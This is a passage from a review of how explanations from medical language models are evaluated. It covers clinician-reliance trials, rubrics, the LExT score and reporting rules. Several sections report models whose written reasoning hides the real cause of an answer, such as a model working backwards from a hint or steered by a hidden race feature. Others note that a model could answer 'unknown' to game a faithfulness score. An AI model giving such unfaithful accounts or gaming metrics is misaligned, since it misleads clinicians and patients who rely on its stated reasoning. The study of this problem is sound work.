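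Others examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. In an example that Barez and colleagues cite, a model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Its activations indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

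In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this kind of inspection to hospital notes. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into thousands of separate features, on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. In each version, one feature best predicted that a patient was Black. It responded to words such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

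Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened this feature artificially while the models read summaries of 500 hospital stays. They asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and why. The share of "yes" answers rose by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature associated with white patients had almost no effect. The researchers searched the models' reasoning for certain words about race and found none of them.

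This is strong evidence that an explanation can omit the main cause of an answer, because the researchers controlled the cause. It is weaker evidence about race. The feature also responded to violence, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. And when Ahsan and Wallace suppressed the feature in more realistic clinical tasks, bias did not reliably decrease.

Redundant clues are also a problem when researchers inspect activations. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied a technique in which researchers replace part of a model's activations to see how the output changes. Changing one place at a time generally can't reveal how two places work together. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they sought was more than ten times as visible when they changed both places at once. In a model like Model One,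 the surgery and the leg could be just as hard to detect from its activations as from outside the model.

The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Barez and colleagues add that the most detailed techniques are resource-intensive and don't scale well to large models.

### Free-text answers

Most of these medical tests use multiple-choice exam questions, while doctors and patients usually get free text. Jiang and colleagues found no faithfulness test that covered free-text reasoning over a patient's long-term record. Ahsan and Wallace used real notes, but the answers were yes or no. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), which tests models that interpret medical images, comes a little closer to free text because some of its questions call for a short phrase. It changes one important detail in the model's own reasoning, such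 as left to right, so that a reader relying on the edited text would reach a different answer.

Longer answers make it harder to tell whether the answer has changed. If a model first writes "pulmonary embolism" and then, after a deletion, "probably a clot, but consider heart failure", a doctor or a judge model would have to decide whether that is a new answer. They would have to do this for every deletion, and their disagreements would affect the faithfulness score.

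## Whether the explanation improves the reader's decision

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to a doctor who would have made the same decision without it. To measure usefulness, researchers give one group of readers a model's advice alone and another group the same advice with an explanation, then compare their decisions. The share of correct decisions, the most obvious measure, can rise even as readers get worse at noticing bad advice.

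### Following right and wrong advice

Suppose a model tells doctors whether each of 100 breathless patients has a clot, and it is right about 80 of them. The only options are yes and no, so a doctor who rejects the advice decides the opposite. The table shows invented results.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 68 of 80 (85%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
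| Right advice rejected | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 | 4 |
| **Correct decisions** | **76** | **80** |

The explanations raised doctors' accuracy from 76% to 80%, but doctors accepted 16 of the model's errors instead of 12. The whole gain came from doctors rejecting correct advice less often. They also became worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice. Without explanations, they followed correct advice 25 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and with explanations the gap was only 15 points. They could have reached 80% by following all of the model's advice.

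Explanations prevented eight wrongful rejections and added four wrongful acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a wrongful acceptance is more than twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right about only 60 patients and the doctors followed its advice at the same rates, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from 67 to 65.

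Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The simplest way to calculate failures is:

Over-reliance = (wrong advice followed) / (all wrong advice)

Under-reliance = (right advice rejected) / (all right advice)

In the example, explanations raise over-reliance from 60% to 80% and reduce under-reliance from 15% to 5%. However, some of the doctors who "followed" wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. To separate these cases, many researchers record a decision before showing the advice and another one afterwards. They then calculate two rates:

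Relative AI reliance = (reader switches to the right advice) / (reader was wrong at first and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance = (reader keeps the right answer) / (reader was right at first and the advice was wrong)

Ideally both relative rates are 100%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the simpler approach, ten used the two relative rates, and two used a third scheme. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so most of this research provides little evidence about doctors.

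*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more demanding benchmark, which is the accuracy of the best possible combination of the person's judgement and the model's advice. If a doctor and a model make different mistakes, this combination could be more accurate than either alone.

### Can an explanation vouch for a single decision?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that an explanation can't improve the reader's decision. Cinà, Röber and colleagues report the argument and reply to it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025). Ghassemi and her co-authors accept that explanations can help people understand how a system behaves in general, but argue that an explanation can reassure a doctor about one patient only if she can judge whether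 it makes sense for that patient. Too often, they argue, she can't and has to rely on unjustified intuition. Mesinovic and colleagues cite the same article in support of rigorous validation, which means testing how well a system performs on patients at the hospital that built it and elsewhere.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly affects images. If a tool highlights the part of a scan that contains a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. An entry in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so if the tool singles out body mass index and blood sugar, the doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons. They add that an explanation is one piece of evidence among several, and that doctors already weigh conflicting test results. A doctor who spots an odd explanation might also uncover a fault that affects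 many other patients.

The first reply seems to defend language models' explanations too, because sentences also have clear meanings. A doctor can check each finding in Text P against the record. She still can't tell whether the model used any of them, so Ghassemi and her co-authors are right that P can't justify trust in Model Two's answer. But she can use P's argument to check the diagnosis, as she could use a textbook's. The danger is that P gives only one side, and she may not think of what it leaves out. Experiments are needed to show whether doctors check explanations this carefully.

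### Explanations of biased image models

The best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), predates the medical use of language models. It randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to see an image model's predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one.

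Without AI input, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. The improvement of about two points from adding explanations to the biased model was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

The explanations gave the clinicians a reason to doubt the predictions. According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan news article about the study, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. No other trial here comes as close to testing an honest explanation from Model Two, such as "the referral letter mentions an embolism", but the highlights mostly didn't lead the clinicians to discount the predictions. A plain sentence might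 have worked better than a highlighted image.

Explanations may also add little when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the important areas. The gain from adding the map was not significant.

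### Experiments with language models

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), an early study of written explanations, measured how often doctors agreed with a diagnosis, not how accurate their judgements were. Three doctors saw 500 pairs of a patient's complaints and a recorded diagnosis, each with an explanation by GPT-3.5, and later judged mostly the same pairs without explanations. They accepted the diagnosis as reasonable about 4 to 9 percentage points more often when they saw an explanation. The prompt gave GPT-3.5 the diagnosis and asked why the complaints matched it, so the explanations were meant to support the diagnosis.

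The extra agreement may have been correct, because the diagnoses came from doctors who had seen the patients. The three doctors later judged 500 diagnoses by a separate model, again with GPT-3.5's explanations. Only 131 matched the recorded diagnoses, but the doctors accepted between 89% and 97% of the 500. Umerenkov and colleagues suggest that the model's diagnoses suited the complaints better because it had no other information. This is plausible, since the same complaints often fit several illnesses. But over-reliance would produce the same figures, and no doctor judged these diagnoses without an explanation.

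The doctors were also inconsistent about errors in the explanations. Among 388 recorded diagnoses that all three accepted, at least two doctors found an error in 5% of the explanations, and at least one did in 30%. Many of the errors that only one doctor noticed were real.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. The table gives ranges because the study reported separate rates for sound and faulty explanations.

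| What radiologists saw | Model's own accuracy | Gain over no help | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

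Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this when reasoning is compared with the five ranked diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, but followed correct advice more often.

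GPT-4 also got one more case out of 20 right when it reasoned step by step, which probably accounts for part of the gain. On the cases where its correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this analysis drops the cases where the help made the most difference, and that the reasoning still showed a benefit in another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. Step-by-step reasoning therefore probably helps, but only modestly, and the benefit was measured with an old model. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists.

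The study also suggests how readers might respond to Text Q, which gives the right diagnosis but a bad reason for it. Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was faulty, compared with 90.8% when it was correct. Either they already knew the diagnosis or they didn't read the reasons closely. In both cases an error like Q's would have done little to dissuade them.

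Other experiments find that explanations don't protect readers from bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of the benefit, and adding step-by-step reasoning didn't restore it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

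Several trials gave doctors access to a whole model, so they can't isolate the effect of its explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

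### When the evidence seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied citations as explanations. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, with the passages it cited from guidelines and textbooks. They rated whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could change their own.

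Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, so they were fairly selective, but the averages hide a large difference:

- When the system was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians switched in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported the system's answer, and in 34% if they didn't.
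- When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't.

A passage can concern the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues think physicians often missed this difference. They acknowledge that they did not randomise the citations or include a group without them, and that the alarming figure rests on 23 decisions. The cause could also run the other way, because a physician already inclined to switch may have been more willing to see support in the passage. Some of the overall gain might come from having a second look at the question.

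Only 48 of the 736 decisions in this study tested whether a physician would hold on to a right answer, and such cases will become rarer as models improve and give fewer wrong answers. Researchers can deliberately add wrong advice, but overall accuracy will then not reflect real use, as the invented example with 60 right answers showed. It is better to report physicians' responses to right and wrong advice separately, then calculate accuracy at the model's real error rate.

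Another useful design replaces the real explanations with bad ones. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers scrambled a dosing model's explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians. If clinicians accept doses just as readily with scrambled explanations, the content of the explanations isn't persuading them.

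### Why ratings of clarity or trust are no substitute

Asking doctors whether an explanation was clear or trustworthy is far cheaper than running a trial, and Mesinovic and colleagues suggest collecting feedback on clarity as part of evaluation. Such feedback can identify explanations that nobody understands, but it doesn't predict doctors' decisions well. In Spitzer's study, radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, but those who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong advice at least twice as often as the others.

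In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on a system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Even a perfect correlation would not make the ratings a measure of good decisions, because following advice is only good when the advice is right. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance, and those who used the AI's explanations more tended to report more, so a high rating may partly reflect a failure to check the advice.

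Trust can also rise for bad reasons. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased trust in a model's answers even when the researchers chose the citations at random. Afolabi and colleagues found that lay people's trust was almost unrelated to physicians' accuracy ratings for two of the three models they tested.

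### What decisions cannot show

Model One and Model Two give the same advice and the same text, P, so a doctor would make the same decision with either. A trial could still expose the danger of Model Two if some patients' referral letters contained a wrong suspicion. The model would repeat the suspicion with a convincing explanation, and over-reliance would rise. But the trial would not show that the letters were the cause, and a trial in which every letter was right would not detect the danger.

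Counting advice as either followed or rejected also misses cases where doctors adapt it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested 228 US critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from a prediction model, not a language model. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by following every recommendation. When the advice was poor, many chose a better treatment close to the recommended one. A follow-or-reject measure would record this as rejection, although the advice had probably influenced the decision. The physicians' accuracy was not significantly better than their 47.1% without AI, so adapting the advice limited the harm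 of poor recommendations more than it added a benefit.

All these calculations also need a known right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues had five experts rate every possible treatment for six cases in advance, which would be impractical for thousands of cases. Where experts disagree, as they might about a full dose of blood thinner for the breathless woman, we can't tell whether a doctor who rejected the advice relied on it too little.

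Most of the experiments used written cases, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where doctors' notes were similar whether or not the doctors had a chatbot's assessment. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors didn't copy the assessments. This is reassuring, but the notes would also be similar if the doctors and the chatbot usually agreed, and the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

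Patients who read an explanation have other decisions to make, such as whether to take a medicine or go back to hospital. For the breathless woman, a fair test would compare patients who received only the diagnosis with patients who also received a plain-language explanation. Researchers would ask both groups what they would do if they coughed up blood at home, and whether they would stop their blood thinner once they felt better. Asking whether the explanation was easy to read would not show whether it improved these decisions.

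## Proposals for a standard evaluation

None of the measures described so far has become a standard, so research teams usually choose or build their own. The review *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* covers 40 studies, of which 20 reported accuracy, 12 an F1 score and 9 sensitivity. Clinicians supplied the correct answers in 22 studies, and trained non-experts, such as medical students, did so in 10. In 2024, a team testing chatbots on emergency care found no standard tool for judging health advice, so they built one from earlier papers and the opinions of emergency physicians (*Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*). *MedCEG* (2025) describes its assessment of clinical reasoning as standardized. Three judge models applied the assessment, which is also intended for grading medical students.

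### The argument for a common standard

Proposals for a standard evaluation start from the problem that results from two studies can't be compared unless both measured the same thing in the same way. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a paper on radiology research, describes methods so inconsistent that readers and reviewers struggle to interpret the results. Suppose three trainee doctors gave one company's explanations an average of 4.2 out of 5, and a judge model gave another company's explanations 62% on a rubric. A hospital couldn't tell from these figures which product gives better explanations. It would probably learn more by testing both products on its own patients' records, but few hospitals have the staff to do this for every new model.

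A standard also requires agreement on what to measure. Researchers don't agree on what clinical reasoning is, but this is less of an obstacle if the standard covers narrower properties. Two doctors with different ideas of clinical reasoning can still agree that Text Q is wrong about the X-ray, and that the explanation mentioning only the woman's surgery leaves out her leg.

Finally, the argument assumes that what to measure can be settled once for all users, and that the test will remain a good one over time. This assumption is much more doubtful, and the main objections to a standard challenge it.

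One objection to a standard evaluation is that readers need different things. Two evaluations from 2026 would reward opposite styles. Ajmal M. and colleagues graded explanations partly on professional presentation. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which tests models in simulated consultations, used GPT-5 to grade how well patients without medical training could understand the explanations, and marked down unnecessary medical terms. Text P, which uses "pulmonary embolism" without explaining it, would probably do better on the first than on the second, and neither grade would be wrong. A standard could handle this by naming the reader and the task before scoring starts, but it would then be a set of tests rather than a single one.

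Another objection is that developers train their models to raise a fixed score, which may then rise without any improvement in the explanations. McKinney and colleagues note that public test questions may end up in training data. New or secret test cases would solve that part of the problem, but they would not help if the scoring method itself rewarded the wrong qualities.

The most serious objection for patients is that a single score can hide dangerous errors. McKinney and colleagues make a related point about MedHELM, whose overall score can hide large differences in performance across its 121 clinical tasks. The score for a single explanation has the same problem if good grammar can make up for a missing warning.

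These objections are strong against a universal score but much weaker against a shared test for a stated task and reader that gives a separate result for each part. Existing proposals include both kinds.

### LExT, a single composite score

*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) combines several automatic measures into one Language Explanation Trustworthiness score. The score has two parts, plausibility and faithfulness, each ranging from 0 to 1.

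Plausibility is the average of two figures, called correctness and consistency. To calculate correctness, a program uses BERT to measure how similar the tested model's explanation is to an expert's. This is far too generous on its own. Against an expert's explanation about pain relief for rib fractures, a piece of gibberish about a computing lesson scored 0.88. An empty explanation scored 0.31 against another expert text. Shailya and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by a weight:

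Weight = (medical terms in both texts / medical terms in the model's explanation)^0.2

The gibberish shares no medical terms with the expert's text, so its score falls to 0. Because of the exponent, the weight is still 0.72 when only one term in five is shared. When the check on terms fails, a larger model (Llama 70B) writes a question that the explanation would answer, and the program compares it with the original question.

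Consistency is one minus the variance in the similarity between the model's explanation and the expert's text, measured over five repeated runs and again over three rewordings of the prompt.

Faithfulness comes from three tests:

- **Question–answer score.** Llama 70B writes at least five questions based on the explanation. The tested model then decides whether the explanation answers each one, and the score is the share of questions it says yes to.
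- **Counterfactual stability.** Llama 70B rewrites the explanation so that it supports the opposite answer. The tested model reads the rewritten version and answers the question again. It gets +1 if it switches, 0 if it gives no meaningful answer and −1 if it keeps its answer. The team rescales the result to between 0 and 1.
- **Contextual faithfulness.** The tested model names the five words in the case that it most needed, and the team redacts all of them. If the model still gives an answer, it scores 0. If it says it doesn't know, the team removes the words one at a time, and the score is the share of "unknown" replies.

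LExT is the harmonic mean of the two halves:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

The harmonic mean of plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) equals their ordinary average minus a penalty, (P − F)² / [2(P + F)], which grows as the two scores move apart. A model with a plausibility of 0.9 and a faithfulness of 0.1 gets 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The harmonic mean is a sensible choice because plausibility should not make up for a lack of faithfulness.

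The team tested three medical models (BioMistral, Meditron and MMed-Llama 3) and three general ones, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on two datasets. QPain has cases about pain relief, and PubMedQA has yes-or-no questions about medical research.

| Model | QPain: P | QPain: F | QPain: LExT | PubMedQA: P | PubMedQA: F | PubMedQA: LExT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
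| Meditron | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MMed-Llama 3 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Shailya and colleagues' conclusion that Llama 3 and Gemma outperformed the medical models is only partly true. MMed-Llama 3 beat Gemma on QPain and came very close to Llama 3 on PubMedQA. Gemma's score nearly halved from PubMedQA to QPain, mostly because it scored zero for contextual faithfulness there.

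The plausibility half of LExT barely distinguishes the models. Consistency was between 0.96 and 1.00 for all of them, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is always small. In one example from the study, a model's explanation had turned into nonsense by the fifth run, and its similarity to the expert's text fell from 0.87 to 0.32. If the other four runs had all scored 0.87, consistency would still have been about 0.95. The ranking by LExT is therefore almost identical to the ranking by faithfulness.

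The faithfulness half also has problems. In 11 of the 12 results, the published figure equals the average of counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness, so the question–answer score seems to have been left out. The exception is Meditron on QPain, whose figure is well below that average. Counterfactual stability also rewards a model for accepting whatever argument it reads, although researchers counted much the same behaviour as a fault in the hint experiments.

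A model can raise its contextual faithfulness score by answering "unknown". Meditron had the second-highest score on QPain (0.589), and Shailya and colleagues say this is because it replies "unknown" by default. Nobody had trained Meditron to do well on LExT, but a developer could teach a model the same habit to raise its score, which is the worry about fixed targets.

Shailya and colleagues report no comparison between LExT and human ratings, so there is no evidence that doctors would trust the explanations that score highest. Much larger models may also behave differently on these tests.

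### Rubrics for clinical reasoning

In their October 2026 review, Jiang and colleagues asked which existing rubrics and benchmarks could score a model's reasoning over a patient's whole record. They divided the task into six parts: summarising the problem, following events over time, handling changes in the evidence, choosing between diagnoses and treatments, expressing the right degree of uncertainty, and being faithful. No instrument they found covers all six.

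Some of the gaps matter for the breathless woman. TIMER-Eval tests whether a model puts events in the right order and recognises trends, but not whether it understands that a later entry replaces an earlier one. If a scan ruled out a clot, it should override the words "suspected embolism" in her letter, and a model that just listed both would mislead her doctor. Another benchmark tested whether models preserve the uncertainty in clinical documents. They did so less than half the time, and their errors included turning a "possible" finding into a definite one. MamaBench has 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children, and in each pair one changed detail changes the correct diagnosis. Of the benchmarks in the review, it comes closest to testing how models handle changed evidence, but it covers a single specialty and uses short cases.

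Jiang and colleagues make five commitments for a future rubric:

1. **Yes-or-no items.** Developers describe each quality in words for human raters, then break it down into yes-or-no items for automatic scoring.
2. **Separate scores for completeness and correctness.** A text can cover everything on a checklist and still be wrong.
3. **Case-specific weights with a safety cap.** Before scoring, the case authors list what an answer must, may and must not contain. Missing a safety-critical item limits the total, however good the rest is.
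4. **Checks on the order of events.** These include whether the model recognises that a later record replaces an earlier one.
5. **Chance-corrected agreement.** Studies report a statistic such as kappa, and check judge models for position bias.

The safety cap answers the objection that one number hides dangerous errors, but it can also hide other differences. In the weighted rubric for the woman's case, P scored 74% and Q scored 58%, although both missed a critical item, the warning about bleeding. If missing it capped the score at 40%, both would score 40%. The cap would rightly mark P as unsafe to act on alone, but the score would no longer show that P reasons correctly and Q doesn't.

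The commitments are recommendations, and nobody has tested them as a set. The review is also less complete than a systematic one. One person screened the sources, and the team kept no full log of its searches. The team found one clinical study that tested faithfulness by experiment, in which Afolabi and colleagues redacted reasoning steps one at a time, and no clinical work that intervened on a model's internal representations. However, Bolla and colleagues also tested faithfulness by experiment, using deletion tests, and Ahsan and Wallace intervened on internal representations in an experiment with hospital notes, so the gap in research on faithfulness is a little smaller than the review suggests.

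The same three researchers published their own rubric, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), in September 2026 and revised it in October. It covers only "expressed" reasoning, meaning what a reader can see in the response. It has seven domains: factual accuracy, reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, temporal reasoning, uncertainty, safety and communication. Most have several parts, and raters score each part from 1 to 5 using written descriptions. For example, a response scores 1 for harm avoidance if it recommends a treatment that the patient's details rule out.

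Several of the rules deal with problems that weaken other expert ratings. Raters judge a list of possible diagnoses by what was known at the time, not by the diagnosis that doctors later confirmed. They mark a part "not applicable" if the question doesn't call for that kind of reasoning and "indeterminate" if they can't decide, so neither is mistaken for a low score. If an error affects two domains, they record it once and link it to both.

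Safety has a separate flag. Before anyone reads the responses, the case authors specify which errors would be critical, and any response with one of them is flagged whatever its other scores are. The flag is necessary because the optional overall score can hide a safety failure. Under the rubric's three sets of weights, a response that scores 1 for safety and 5 in every other domain would score 4.6 overall for diagnosis, 4.8 for long patient records and 4.0 for communication, all of which look excellent. The separate flag also avoids the safety cap's problem of giving P and Q the same score.

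The rubric doesn't yet follow all of the review's commitments. It uses five-point scales instead of yes-or-no items, and its temporal domain doesn't cover whether a later record replaces an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues state that nobody has tested whether raters agree, whether the scores reflect clinical reasoning, or whether they are useful in practice. The nearest evidence on agreement comes from the Assessment of Reasoning Tool, which medical schools use and which influenced several of the rubric's domains. Trained examiners using a later version of that tool reached only fair-to-good agreement on reasoning. Jiang and colleagues recommend a pilot on 10 to 20 cases before any large study.

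Ajmal M. and colleagues also scored seven qualities, but the two rubrics divide them differently. Their rubric gives one grade for covering the key findings without irrelevant detail, while the newer rubric grades coverage and relevance separately. A thorough but rambling explanation would get one middling grade on their rubric, but a high grade and a low grade on the newer one. So although both rubrics have seven headings, they are no more comparable than two rating scales.

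### Requirements that rise with risk

Mesinovic and colleagues propose asking for more explanation as the risk to patients grows. Their 2025 roadmap has four phases:

| Phase | Use | Risk | Explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Administrative work, such as discharge summaries | Low | Basic traceability |
| 2 | Patient education and appointment summaries | Moderate | Explanations adapted to the reader's literacy |
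| 3 | Advice to clinicians, who make the decision | High | Step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines |
| 4 | Triage or treatment suggestions without a clinician's oversight | Very high | Full transparency, records for auditors and explanations of changing risk |

This deals well with the objection that needs differ between uses, because a discharge summary doesn't have to meet the same requirements as treatment advice. But the phases sort uses by type, and a use that looks administrative can still be dangerous. If the breathless woman's discharge summary left out her blood thinner, her family doctor might not continue it, and she could have another clot.

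The roadmap also sets no pass marks. Mesinovic and colleagues suggest feedback from clinicians, prompts that check whether an explanation agrees with its sources, and comparison with reference explanations, but they don't assign these methods to phases. Their example of a "faithfulness" test is whether the reasons for choosing a blood pressure drug agree with guidelines, which is a test of source consistency. P could meet the requirement for phase 3, even when it comes from Model Two.

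### Reporting guidelines

A reporting guideline is a checklist of what researchers should describe about their study. It doesn't tell them which measure to use. Many journals now require such a checklist, according to McKinney and colleagues.

TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in medicine generally. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) set out its 19 main items and 50 subitems in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to every study, and the rest depend on the study's design and task. According to McKinney and colleagues, the guideline emphasizes transparency and reporting performance for each task.

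CHART is a reporting guideline for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Its developers consulted 531 people through a Delphi process, in which participants comment on a draft in rounds until they largely agree, and then held panel meetings with 48 of them. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* presents the resulting 12 items and 39 subitems, several of which cover how the chatbot's answers are graded. Authors should define the reference standard for a successful answer, describe how they evaluated performance, report the number and characteristics of the evaluators, and say whether the evaluators knew which chatbot they were grading. They should also explain how they chose the sample size.

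These questions address weaknesses in existing studies. For example, most of the studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed didn't report that their raters were blind to the source of the text. A reader who knows that two trainees graded 20 explanations can judge how much to trust the average grade.

However, a team can answer every question on a checklist and still use a poor measure, or one that nobody else uses. In *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, one research team reported that their study didn't use a reference standard. Readers can take this honest answer into account. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, the researchers followed CHART and measured eight outcomes of their own choosing, including safety, accuracy, empathy and readability. Another team could follow CHART just as carefully and measure different outcomes.

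Authors also leave out many of the items on the checklists. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney care and found that details of the data and prompts were often missing. Some of those studies may predate the guideline, so reporting could improve.

### What the law asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support explains which products qualify. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

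This condition is close to what many doctors want from an explanation, but it doesn't include a measure. It is also unclear what "the basis" means when the advice comes from a language model. P gives the doctor a medical argument that she can check against the record. But if Model Two wrote P, the answer depended on the letter's words "suspected embolism", which P doesn't mention, so the doctor could review the whole argument without learning what the advice was based on.

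The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that users can interpret the output. According to Shailya and colleagues, it also calls for clear instructions about a system's capabilities, limitations and risks. The Act includes no measure of explanation quality. Mesinovic and colleagues cite a reading of European data protection and health law under which clinicians need a "sufficient grasp" of the medical factors behind a model's output, but this leaves open how to test whether their grasp is sufficient.

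Lawmakers may be wise not to name a measure in law. If they had written in BARTScore in 2023, when it looked like the best automatic score for mental-health explanations, companies might still have to report it. But vague requirements also cause problems. According to Mesinovic and colleagues, some tools that diagnose diabetic eye disease performed well but faced legal challenges because clinicians couldn't adequately explain the tools' decisions. Without an agreed test, a company can't know in advance whether its explanations will be good enough.

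Frequent updates are a further problem for regulators. Mesinovic and colleagues point out that the FDA has struggled with products that change after approval, and developers release new language models often. Any score for explanations would apply only to the version tested.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it measures | Who does the work | Testing so far | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
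| LExT | Similarity to an expert's text, stability, and responses to edited text | Programs and a larger model, after an expert writes a reference | Six small models on two datasets, with no check against human ratings | Reversed inferences, many omissions, readers' decisions |
| Five commitments for a rubric | Nothing directly; they guide the design of a rubric | Developers of the rubric | None as a set | Faithfulness, which needs separate experiments |
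| Expressed-reasoning rubric | Seven domains of visible reasoning, with a safety flag | Clinicians write a key for each case, then raters score | None for reliability or validity | What drove the answer, readers' decisions |
| Four-phase roadmap | Nothing directly; it matches explanations to risk | Developers, hospitals and regulators | None | Measures and pass marks |
| TRIPOD-LLM and CHART | Nothing directly; they list what studies should report | Authors and journals | Consensus among experts, and a pilot for CHART | The choice of measure |
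| US and EU law | Nothing directly; they require reviewable advice or transparent systems | Companies and regulators | Not applicable | Any measure of explanations |

Only LExT and the expressed-reasoning rubric produce a score, and there is no evidence that a higher score on either means a better explanation. The reporting guidelines have the widest support, perhaps because they don't require anyone to agree on what a good explanation is.

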